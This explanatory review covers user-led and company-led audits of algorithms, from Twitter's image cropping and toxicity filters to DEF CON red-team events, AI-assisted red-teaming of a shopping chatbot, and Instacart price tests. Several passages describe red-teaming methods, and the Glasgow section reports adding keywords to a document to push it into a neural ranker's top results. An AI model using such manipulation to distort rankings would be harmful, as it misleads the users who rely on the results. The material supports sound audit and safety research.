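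Working in groups helped people see what they didn't know. One group discussing YouTube's recommendations asked whether the user had turned on personalised advertisements and what the user had searched for before. But the groups often couldn't tell which explanation was right. Twice as many women as men took part in the study, and no applicants described themselves as very conservative, so it may have missed biases that other people would have noticed.

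### Who does the work

Li and colleagues studied how users divided the work in four audits on Twitter. The first was the cropping audit. The second was about ImageNet Roulette, an art project that let people upload a photograph and see how an AI model labelled them. The third was about Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old European paintings and often made people of colour look white. The fourth began in November 2019, when the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns.

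The researchers collected 17,984 relevant tweets and sorted them by the part each played in the audit. They sorted 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier on these to sort the rest.

| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 6% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplied evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
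| Spread information | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Gave social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69% | 13% | 8% | 0.3% |

The classifier was right 88% of the time, so the smallest percentages could easily be wrong. But it is clear that very few people proposed explanations in any of the four audits, and that most tweets in the cropping audit expressed surprise or anger. Of the 10,160 people who took part in that audit, 94% posted only once.

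Much of this activity isn't auditing in the usual sense, since a tweet that only expresses anger doesn't test the algorithm. Li and colleagues argue that such tweets still mattered because together they drew the attention of journalists, companies and regulators. That is plausible, but their study only describes who posted what, so it can't establish what caused a company to act. Only 15% of tweets in the cropping audit offered explanations or evidence, but that was about 1,700 tweets, a lot of testing for an effort nobody organised.

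The four audits also differed in what they revealed. The artists behind ImageNet Roulette had built it to expose offensive labels, so users supplied vivid examples of a problem that experts already knew about. About 600,000 images were later removed from the data set behind it. Portrait AI's users found a fault that its developer had apparently missed or ignored. The developer added an apology to the app's description and promised a fix, but hadn't delivered one when the study came out.

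The Apple Card audit is the hardest to judge. Users showed that partners in some couples received very different credit limits, but New York's financial regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination against women. When Li and colleagues asked for the data, they learned that the regulator had lost the investigation files and that its remaining records did not give applicants' gender, so neither they nor the users could check its conclusion.

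### IndieLabel

A single user can't read thousands of a system's decisions, so most users have only a few examples as evidence. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) introduced a tool called IndieLabel to solve this problem. They used it to audit Perspective API, a filter that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as The New York Times use it to decide which comments to reject or send to a moderator.

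According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an audit that covers several topics takes about half an hour. The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool picks comments across the range of toxicity, with extra ones near the line between toxic and non-toxic, where the user's opinion is hardest to predict.

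The tool then trains for about 30 seconds to predict how the user would rate thousands of other comments. It uses collaborative filtering, the method film services use to recommend films by finding viewers with similar tastes. Here, the tool compares the user with the people whose ratings trained the filter. If the user agrees with some of them about the first 20 comments, the tool predicts that the user would agree with them about others too.

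Next, the user picks a topic, or creates one by listing words, and sees a chart of where the filter's scores differ from the predicted ratings. The user reads the comments behind the differences, selects examples, and writes a report that explains what the filter gets wrong. IndieLabel measures the filter against one person's judgement, whereas an ordinary test treats a fixed set of labels as correct.

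People disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. An audit that used only average ratings would hide these differences.

Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 17 people who had no technical training. The participants found the same kinds of problems that experts had found in the filter, and some that experts had seldom reported. The filter let through veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Stanford HAI adds that the filter flagged too many comments about sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

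Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable. An IndieLabel report can therefore show that the filter's output differs from a particular user's judgment, but someone still has to decide whose standard the filter should follow.

Another limit is that the tool predicts most of the user's ratings. In a made-up example, suppose a user would disagree with the filter about 100 of 1,000 comments, and the tool predicts the user's opinion correctly 85% of the time. It would find 85 of the 100 disagreements, but also report 135 false ones among the other 900 comments. Most of the disagreements on the chart would then be the tool's mistakes. The user can correct for this by reading the comments before reporting them, but can't safely quote the chart's totals.

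The method also requires the individual ratings people gave to train the system, or something similar, and companies don't usually publish these. If a company won't cooperate, users can run the tool on another organisation's website, but must then rely on public pressure to get anything changed. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version that sends users' reports to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of known flaws in AI systems. Similar tools exist for other products, such as WeAudit for image generators.

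### Auditing search results in Glasgow

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in Glasgow in which 21 people examined a search engine for Wikipedia. The participants compared two ways of ranking results for the query "famous doctor". Keyword matching did badly, while an AI model called MonoT5 got a perfect score on a standard measure of how near the top a ranking places relevant results.

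The participants also thought that MonoT5's results were more relevant, but one group wrote of the doctors listed, "All dead? All men?" Most of the doctors were also European. The measure ignores these patterns, so a ranking could get a perfect score and still give readers a skewed idea of who becomes a famous doctor.

Experts have other measures that check whether a ranking represents different groups, so it would be too generous to say that the participants found something experts had overlooked. Participants also knew what to look for, because the facilitators had begun each workshop with a search for "chemist" that showed little diversity of gender or ethnicity. The workshops were only partly user-led, since the researchers chose the queries.

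The workshops were better evidence of what users can miss. For the last task, the researchers took a biography that normally ranked 17th for the query "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. These additions moved it into MonoT5's top five. Although the screen showed only five results, participants initially accepted them as genuine and became suspicious only after facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. By then they had seen MonoT5 do well and had come to trust it. An expert who knew of this weakness could have tested for it directly.

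### Auditing chatbots with teachers in Hawai'i

Hawai'i requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and teachers there increasingly use AI to prepare lessons. In March 2025, Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four workshops with 22 teachers on O'ahu to find out what problems the teachers had encountered and what auditing tools they would want (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, 2026).

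One teacher used ChatGPT to organise the traditional stories a class would read during the year. It mixed up two stories about the hero Māui, one about finding the Hawaiian islands and one about catching the sun. Only someone who knew both stories would have spotted this, and a general test of accuracy probably wouldn't include either. Other teachers complained that AI models used phrases no native speaker would write, left out the ʻokina (a letter in the Hawaiian alphabet that looks like an apostrophe), and presented the islands' history from the American government's point of view.

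Earlier research had reported some of these problems, such as missing ʻokina. The researchers also prompted some of the discussion by showing the teachers preselected AI outputs, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples. An outsider might have thought the pineapples made the puzzle more Hawaiian, but many Hawaiians associate them with colonisation. Teachers said that AI models kept producing pineapples and that they would prefer kalo (taro), a plant their pupils know from their own lives.

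The teachers wanted tools that would identify an output's sources, show whether it gave a Western or a Native Hawaiian account, and flag problems. Existing tools can cite sources, but the teachers wanted to trace a source's genealogy, meaning who had passed the knowledge on and from whom, because Hawaiians traditionally use this to judge whether to trust a source. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should help decide what an audit looks for, and that people should audit together rather than alone.

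### Harms that appear in one person's conversations

Involving users in audits also helps when a chatbot remembers past conversations, because an auditor who opens a new account has no history with it. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous dieting advice because of things they told it over several months. The company can read those conversations, but the user may be the only person outside the company who has the evidence. An auditor could write months of conversation for a simulated user, but would have to guess which details lead to the bad advice.

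A user who suspects that a chatbot gives bad advice because of their past conversations can test this by asking the same question several times with its memory on and several times with it off. The repetition is needed because the chatbot's answers vary. If the bad advice appears only with memory on, the history is probably responsible. But one person's test can't show how many other people get similar advice, and sharing the conversations would reveal private information.

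### Anecdotes and mistaken theories

The examples users share are not a fair sample. Suppose Twitter's algorithm had been unbiased and had chosen the white face in half of all pictures. If 1,000 people had each tested one picture, about 500 would have seen it choose the white face. If only those 500 had posted their results, the evidence of bias would have looked overwhelming.

Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single example can prove from problems that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody needed to calculate how often it happened, because it should never happen. A claim that an algorithm favours white faces requires a comparison, which users can make by agreeing on the pictures in advance and publishing every result. In the audit of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, one participant wrote a program to post pairs of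 faces systematically. Users can also pass their suspicions to people with more resources, and researchers later measured how the cropping algorithm treated different races and genders.

Users may also be wrong about how a system works. Business owners believed that Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They discussed and tested the idea for years and attracted a lot of publicity, but they never proved it and their lawsuits failed. Users of the travel site Booking.com, by contrast, easily proved by entering the marks themselves that giving a hotel the lowest mark in every category produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Their finding got little publicity, but Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1.

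A mistaken theory doesn't make the observation behind it false. Even if the ties had explained why Twitter's algorithm preferred McConnell, the preview would still have left out Obama. Users' reports are more reliable when they describe what a system did and treat the cause as a separate question. Public discussion can correct bad theories, as it did with the ties, especially if someone who knows the system takes part. But Shen and colleagues warn that experts who join in could take over.

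### Unpaid work and upsetting material

The people who tested Twitter's algorithm did work that a company would normally pay for. This seems especially unfair when the product harms the people doing the work. DeVos and colleagues suggest that people who have experienced racial bias may be the best people to look for it. That makes sense as a method, but it would give them more work. Teachers who check a chatbot's account of Hawaiian history similarly lose some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save them.

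Companies have no right to users' free labour, even if many people want to do audits because they care about the problem or want a product they rely on to improve. The obvious remedy is to pay them, as researchers already do. Participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues could earn up to $75, and those in Glasgow received £40 each. Shen and colleagues caution that badly designed company rewards could weaken people's own motivation. A company that pays may also want to choose what people test, in which case the audit is no longer led by users. Tools can reduce the work, as IndieLabel does by asking for 20 ratings instead of thousands.

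People who look for harmful content also have to see it. An IndieLabel user who wants to know how the filter treats a slur has to read comments that contain it. Some of the people DeVos and colleagues studied changed their searches to avoid results they expected to find upsetting, or blocked the sources of such material. This protects them, but the people most likely to recognise a harm may then be the least willing to look for it. Organisers can let people choose their topics, warn them about what they will see and allow them to stop at any time. They should also report which topics people avoided, so that readers don't assume those topics had no problems.

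### Whose complaints get attention

Hansson was well known before he complained about the Apple Card, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak soon reported a similar experience. New York's regulator announced its investigation two days after Hansson's first tweet. Li and colleagues found that the ten users whose tweets got the most likes and retweets in the Apple Card audit had a median of about 123,000 followers. In the Portrait AI audit the median was about 4,700, and no regulator stepped in. A credit limit also matters more than a novelty portrait, but even a serious complaint from someone with few followers could easily go unnoticed.

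Famous users can help others by drawing attention to a shared problem, and many people came forward after Hansson did. But a large following doesn't guarantee success, as the 2019 complaint about women's cropped heads shows. It would be better to collect reports in one place, where people could find them without following whoever posted them. Shen and colleagues suggest letting users vote for the most serious reports. Votes would still favour problems that affect large groups, so somebody would also need to read the reports with few votes.

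## How do developer-led audits differ from user-led ones?

A user whose online complaint goes unnoticed may have more success reporting it directly to the company. Many AI companies now invite outsiders to test their products, but the company usually decides what they test and what happens to their reports.

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared developer-led and user-led audits in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. They interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies, all of whom had involved users in testing AI products, and asked 11 of them to comment on two flowcharts. The company controlled the whole audit in one flowchart, while users controlled it in the other and the company could only read the results. The researchers deliberately drew both as extremes, and many real audits fall between them.

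| | Developer-led audit | User-led audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | The company | The users |
| What access testers have | Whatever the company grants, which can include code or unreleased products | Usually only the public product |
| Who takes part | People the company recruits or admits | Anyone who notices the problem and joins in |
| Who owns the results | Usually the company | The users who collected them |
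| Who may publish | The company, and testers if its terms allow | The users, within the law and the product's terms of service |
| Who can fix the fault | The company, which already has the reports | The company, if users can persuade it |

Users can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, including whether a product should exist. A company can steer testers away from such questions by how it writes their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-team exercises and methods. Some instructions told testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and listed its subcategories. Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions limits which harms the exercise can find.

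Developers have more access to a product than its users do. One interviewee had built a website where users could try an unreleased chatbot, so the company could fix faults before release. Developers can also trace a fault to the code or training data. But they don't see the product as its users do. Another interviewee's team wrote fictional profiles to help imagine its users, then realised that the profiles contained only what the team already believed.

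Control over the results matters most when they are embarrassing. Six of the 12 interviewees worried about bad publicity, and one recalled users who looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Another said a user's report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". Companies can write this preference into their terms. X, for example, forbids people who report security flaws through its bounty programme from disclosing them publicly before it closes the report.

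Only the company can fix its product, whoever leads the audit. A developer-led audit shortens the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but users who agree not to publish their findings give up their main way of putting pressure on the company. Deng and colleagues suggest a compromise used in computer security, in which the company gets a fixed period to fix the fault and the tester may publish if it doesn't.

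### Twitter's bias bounty

A bias bounty pays outsiders who demonstrate bias or harm in a system, much as companies pay for reports of security flaws. Twitter held the first one in 2021, for the image-cropping algorithm that users had already audited. Its own researchers had spent four months confirming that the algorithm favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that this work was limited, partly because it reduced race to Black and white. The contest invited outsiders to find what the team had missed.

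Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) let anyone with an account on HackerOne, a website for bug bounties, enter between 30 July and 6 August. Twitter supplied the model and its code, and entrants designed their own tests. Twitter wanted them to combine measurements with qualitative analysis. One of the four judges who chose the winners, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security.

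Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) lists the prizes, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries.

| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The algorithm preferred younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely selected people with white hair |
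| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Adding a border to a picture could prevent the cropping |

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, built a tool that altered faces to make the algorithm more likely to select them. Testing each picture by posting it on Twitter would have been very slow, so access to the model clearly helped. The contest also covered far more kinds of bias in a week than Twitter's researchers had in four months.

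But Twitter's scoring rules influenced what people looked for, because entries earned more points if the bias affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew that this would discourage work on biases against small groups, such as trans people, even though small groups sometimes suffer the worst harms. User-led audits have no scoring rules, but the Apple Card complaints showed that they can still favour people with large followings.

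Twitter's bias bounty paid entrants little. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, calculated that the $7,000 in prizes equalled about two weeks of a software engineer's wages. Roughly 25 of the more than 30 entrants received nothing. A member of Twitter's ethics team said the team would have needed a year to find all the biases that entrants found. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, later announced ten more bias bounties with support from Google.org, offering $10,000 in prizes for the first.

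### DEF CON and other public events

In a public red-team event, a crowd attacks AI models under rules that the organisers set. The best-known event took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers were three outside groups, Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village.

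Participants chose challenges from a board like the one on the quiz show Jeopardy. KQED reported that they could earn 20 points for making a model produce false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for making it show bias against a group. They held 17,469 conversations with the models, an average of fewer than eight each, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*.

The event fell between a developer-led and a user-led audit. Outsiders wrote the challenges, but the companies supplied the models, and some of the people who wrote the final report worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were tested. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the writing team's statement that it did the analysis independently and sent the report to partners in business, government and civil society for review in advance.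 Participants could find new ways to provoke a known problem, but the points board gave them little reason to look for problems the organisers hadn't thought of.

A later DEF CON challenge came closer to an audit because participants had a standard to judge the model against. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that they looked for flaws missing from the model card, the document that describes what a model is supposed to do.

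Governments can run such events too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that enrolled 457 members of the public. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors and a film guide reveal spoilers. Thirty of the highest scorers qualified for a second event, where they tested products that four companies had volunteered.

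Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises correct companies' habit of testing for harms they have defined themselves. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which ran both events. Their argument is partly right, because a public body can choose questions that a company wouldn't, but the participants in these events still worked through scenarios and risk categories that somebody else had picked.

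### Feedback programmes

The simplest way for a company to recruit outsiders is to let them report problems as they use a product. Google's AI Test Kitchen let people try experimental chatbots and report bad behaviour, and OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's outputs. Four of the people Deng and colleagues interviewed had built similar reporting features. OpenAI has also had outsiders test its major models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

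A reporting button can capture real use better than a contest, because people report problems they run into in daily life. But each user sees only their own report, so unless the company publishes the reports, nobody outside it can tell whether a fault affected one person or thousands.

### Recruiting users, guiding them and using their reports

All 12 people Deng and colleagues interviewed struggled to recruit the users they wanted. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or existing customers. One worked at an American company that had few Asian employees but needed people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for the sea between the two countries were offensive. Another team tried to list every relevant combination of identities and was overwhelmed by the number of categories.

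Several interviewees thought user-led audits might solve this problem, because people who share a concern tend to find one another, as Wikipedia's editors do. But paying the participants is harder. A company can easily set a fee for rating 100 sentences, but one interviewee didn't know how to pay people who spend their time chatting and forming theories.

Companies also have to decide how much guidance to give users. Without any, users may misunderstand the task or write reports too vague to act on, but too much can lead them to look only for problems the developers already suspect. If a company asks whether an output is biased against women, for example, users will probably think less about age or disability.

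Taking a majority vote on audit reports can hide the most important ones. One interviewee described a case in which everyone found a sentence harmless except "auditor number 39". A company doing ordinary data labelling would discard that answer as a mistake, but in an audit that person may belong to the only group that recognises the insult.

Managers, however, wanted numbers. When one interviewee couldn't say what percentage of users disliked a recommendation, a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive". Eight of the 12 said their companies prioritized some users' complaints over others'. One admitted that a complaint from researchers at a major institute would be handled before the same complaint from someone at a community college. A private reporting channel therefore doesn't remove the advantage that well-known people have in public.

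These interviewees were all in the United States. They were unusually committed to the work, and three of them did it on their own initiative. Companies without such employees may well do less with users' reports.

### The WeAudit study

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool meant to make users' reports easier to act on. The tool shows side by side the pictures that an image generator produces for two prompts. Users then fill in a form describing what they noticed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. They can also say whether the problem concerns their own identity.

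Forty-five students at a US university spent 40 minutes using the tool to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion, then had three weeks to discuss their findings online. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality.

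The tool offered examples from expert audits to help people get started. Users who looked at more examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but they often submitted close variations on those examples. The tool also showed which topics other users had neglected. Even so, 37% of the tags for affected groups were about race and 32% were about gender.

The researchers then paid 84 other people to check whether the reports made sense. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why the reporter considered an output harmful. For a few reports, most of the checkers didn't understand the reason, but all of the researchers did. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people in groups that had few members among the checkers, which would be the same problem as with auditor number 39.

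Ten professional evaluators of generative AI reviewed the reports, found them useful, and explained how they could use them. The study didn't track whether any report led to a fix. Because the participants were students in two classes, it also doesn't show how well the tool would work for the wider public.

### Auditing a shopping assistant with AI help

AI can take over some of the work of auditing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), a study with three co-authors from eBay, tested how this affects human auditors. The researchers built a shopping chatbot on Google's Gemini 2.5 and asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming, to find failures in it. Each student worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the AI help first.

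In the assisted condition, one AI agent suggested queries, such as which supplements could replace medication that a diabetic mother couldn't afford. A second agent flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. The student could change or reject anything the agents produced.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent | 248 | 310 |
| Successful attacks | 11 | 51 |
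| Mean success rate per auditor | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per auditor | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Answers that auditors rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

Results varied widely between auditors. Thirty did better with AI help, six did worse, and 35 had no success with or without it. The suggestions gave some students ideas when they were stuck, but six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. AI help also didn't broaden what the group tried, since the students had collectively tried every attack strategy and type of failure without it.

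Students often left the agents' work unchanged. They submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited, and one said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The second agent flagged a failure in 275 answers, and students chose the same failure category for 96% of them. But students recorded only 51 successful attacks, so in at least 213 cases they chose the agent's category without counting the attack as successful. The 96% figure therefore probably overstates how often they agreed with the agent that something had gone wrong.

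Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems used in online shopping. They disagreed about which findings to deal with first. One started with the most common type of failure, another with the most severe, and a third with privacy, fairness and policy breaches. They also wanted to know who had taken part in the audit, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a fix to see if it still worked. Finally, they wanted to audit the agents that attack the chatbot, since an agent using outdated attacks could make a weak product look safe.

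### What attack success leaves out

An attack success rate is the share of queries that produce a failure. It is useful for measuring how efficiently someone attacks a system, but poor for measuring how much an audit has revealed. Suppose one auditor sends 20 queries and succeeds with ten, all of them versions of the question about supplements. Another sends 20 and succeeds with three, each of which exposes a different fault. The second auditor has told the company more, despite a success rate of 15% compared with the first auditor's 50%.

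The rate also depends on who decides what counts as a success. In the shopping study, the students judged their own attacks, and in the assisted condition an AI agent pointed out possible failures to them. The agent may have helped them notice real problems or persuaded them to count trivial ones. Park and colleagues suggest that experts could settle this by judging the conversations without knowing which involved AI help.

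Even the wording of the instructions can affect the rate of successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues had an AI agent make 22,500 attacks on five models, using 45 versions of the instructions. Including examples of harm was associated with more successful attacks, while defining the harm was associated with fewer. Attacks also succeeded more often when the description of the risk was very general or very specific than when it was in between. People may respond to instructions differently from an AI agent, but two audits of the same product could report different rates just because their instructions differed.

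A success rate also doesn't show how often ordinary shoppers encounter a fault or how badly it hurts them. A low rate may only mean that the attackers were inexperienced. Without AI help, the students succeeded with 4% of their queries, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot was safe, since the same students found more failures once they had help.

### Is company-run participation only for show?

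Critics suspect that companies invite the public to test their products mainly to look responsible, and Twitter's contest gives them some support. Kayser-Bril points out that Twitter opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, which users could already test by posting pictures, rather than the ones that determined which tweets and advertisements people saw. Twitter had also stopped cropping standard photographs in its mobile app months before the contest, so users' unpaid tests in 2020 had more to do with that change than the prizewinners did.

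But the contest was a strange way to seek good publicity, since it led NBC News to run a headline calling the algorithm racist, ageist, ableist and Islamophobic. Twitter also said it would use the contest's scoring rules in its own risk assessments, although that promise covered future testing and did not fix the algorithm.

The interviews by Deng and colleagues provide better evidence of both action and neglect. One team was building a tool to predict who would donate to an institution. After talking to past donors from minority groups, it realised that its data favoured rich white people and changed how it developed the model. At another company, business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside the product's target market. A third interviewee struggled to get enough resources to test language software with marginalised communities. The data scientists wanted large-scale quantitative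 evidence before approving studies with new groups, but there wasn't enough because nobody had considered these groups as users.

Participation is therefore not always only for show, but these examples don't establish how often companies act on what outsiders tell them. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own statements or from anonymous employees. A company that wanted to answer its critics could publish every finding from a programme, say which ones it had fixed and why it had left the others, and let the original testers retry their attacks.

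## What can pooled data from volunteers show?

A shopper who opens a grocery app sees one price for each item and can't tell whether someone else is seeing a lower one. The company knows, but has little reason to tell shoppers. A large group of volunteers can find out by checking prices at the same time and pooling what they see.

### The Instacart price tests

In September 2025 three American non-profits used this method on Instacart, which sells groceries online from many supermarket chains. They were the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, and the news organisation More Perfect Union. They ran five tests, each at one store: a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., and Targets in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio.

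In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call of about an hour and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time. They took screenshots of the prices, stopped before paying, and answered questions about themselves. They chose in-store pick-up or gave the store's address to keep delivery costs out of the comparison. The fifth test was held in a conference room in Washington so that differences in the volunteers' location couldn't affect the prices. Its results looked the same as those of the other four.

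Altogether 437 people took part, but the organisers could use only 193 of their submissions. Some people had trouble with the screenshots or didn't want to open an account. Others chose the wrong size of Cheerios, added two boxes of pasta instead of one, or shopped at a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul.

The organisers found more than one price for 74% of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the whole basket varied less, by about 7%, because a quarter of the items had only one price and because people who paid more for one item sometimes paid less for another.

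### What the tests prove

In the tests, shoppers saw different prices for the same item from the same store at the same moment. A box of crackers is the same for every shopper, so the difference must come from how somebody set the price.

Volunteers' mistakes can't explain the results either. In Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and the members of each group saw identical prices for every item. About a quarter of the shoppers had a total of $81.24, nearly a quarter had $83.82, and 5% had $86.78. People who picked the wrong box would have had totals that didn't match anyone else's. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

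Losing more than half of the submissions does little to weaken this conclusion, since five reliable screenshots are enough to prove that eggs had five prices. The percentages are less secure. In Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total, but that figure might have been different among the people who didn't finish. The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the US population. Many were active members of Consumer Reports, and all of them could shop and take screenshots while following a video call or group session.

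The tests don't show why a particular person saw a particular price. The organisers compared shoppers by age, race, gender and income, and in some tests by how often they used Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically significant. This fits Instacart's statement that it assigned prices at random, but also a small surcharge on a small group. If 20 of the 193 shoppers belonged to one ethnic group, and totals varied as much everywhere as they did in North Canton, chance alone could produce a difference of about $1 on an $86 basket between that group and everyone else. The tests could therefore easily miss a 1% surcharge.

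The organisers could also compare shoppers using only the information they had asked them for. If Instacart had sorted people by their past purchases at other stores, for example, these comparisons might not have revealed it. A stronger test of random assignment would have the same people shop at several stores on several days. If the same people were repeatedly put in the groups with higher prices, this would be unlikely to be due to chance.

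### Did the tests cost families $1,200 a year?

Groundwork Collaborative estimated in the study that the price differences could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four. It started from Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four people. Seven per cent of that is about $1,220.

The arithmetic is right, but the study describes the result in two ways. In one place it calls the result a "cost swing", and in another it says that a household exposed to average fluctuations will spend roughly an *extra* $1,200. "Cost swing" is the better description because the 7% is roughly the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, which ranged from 4% to 8% in the totals published for the five stores. A household would spend $1,200 more only if it always landed in the most expensive group, and only compared with one that always landed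 in the cheapest.

Most households would be somewhere in between. In North Canton, 13% of shoppers saw a total of $90.47, 21% saw $87.91, and nearly all the rest saw between $84.43 and $84.92. The average was about $86, or 2% more than the lowest total. Based on the same annual spending figure, a household that paid the average would spend about $340 more a year than one that always got the lowest price.

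Even $340 is an extra cost only if everyone would have paid the lowest price without the tests, and screenshots don't show what the normal price was. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test lowered the price for the rest of the shoppers and raised it for nobody.

The estimate also assumes that four adults buy all their groceries through Instacart for a year, always from stores that are running tests, and that those groceries all vary in price as much as these 20 items. It reasonably illustrates how much more the unluckiest shoppers could pay than the luckiest, but it is a poor estimate of what the tests cost a typical family.

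### Instacart's response

Instacart told the organisers that most customers saw the standard price and that the tests were short, random and limited to ten retailers. It said the tests used no personal or demographic data, but that makers of packaged goods might use data about people's behaviour to decide on discounts.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its own costs, and that it had been testing how much to add. The volunteers' screenshots couldn't have shown this, because they recorded the prices but not who set them.

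On 22 December 2025 Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It had offered them to retailers since 2023 and wouldn't say how many customers they had affected, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers can still charge different prices at different branches. According to Consumer Reports, Instacart admitted that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". By then it was also under pressure from Congress, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an investigation the week before, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

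### Uber and Lyft fares

Consumer Reports then applied a similar method to a harder target, the fares of Uber and Lyft, the two largest US ride-hailing companies. Its *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes how 174 volunteers checked fares in March and April 2026. They priced 30 routes online, 15 for each company, across 17 states. For each route, 33 to 65 people looked up the same ride, generally within six minutes of one another and often within the same minute. Volunteers also took rides in 12 in-person tests in Portland, Oregon.

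All 30 routes had at least two clusters of prices 5% or more apart. The median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%. On one route in Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different prices.

Discounts caused much of this spread. At 8:26 one evening, 37 volunteers recorded the fare for the same five-mile Lyft ride in Atlanta. Their starting fares were either about $12.93 or $14.99, a gap of 16%. After discounts, the fares ranged from $2.28 to $14.99. Both companies acknowledge that they use personal data to decide who gets promotions, but deny using it to set base fares. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute the denial, but it questions whether market conditions alone can explain the differences.

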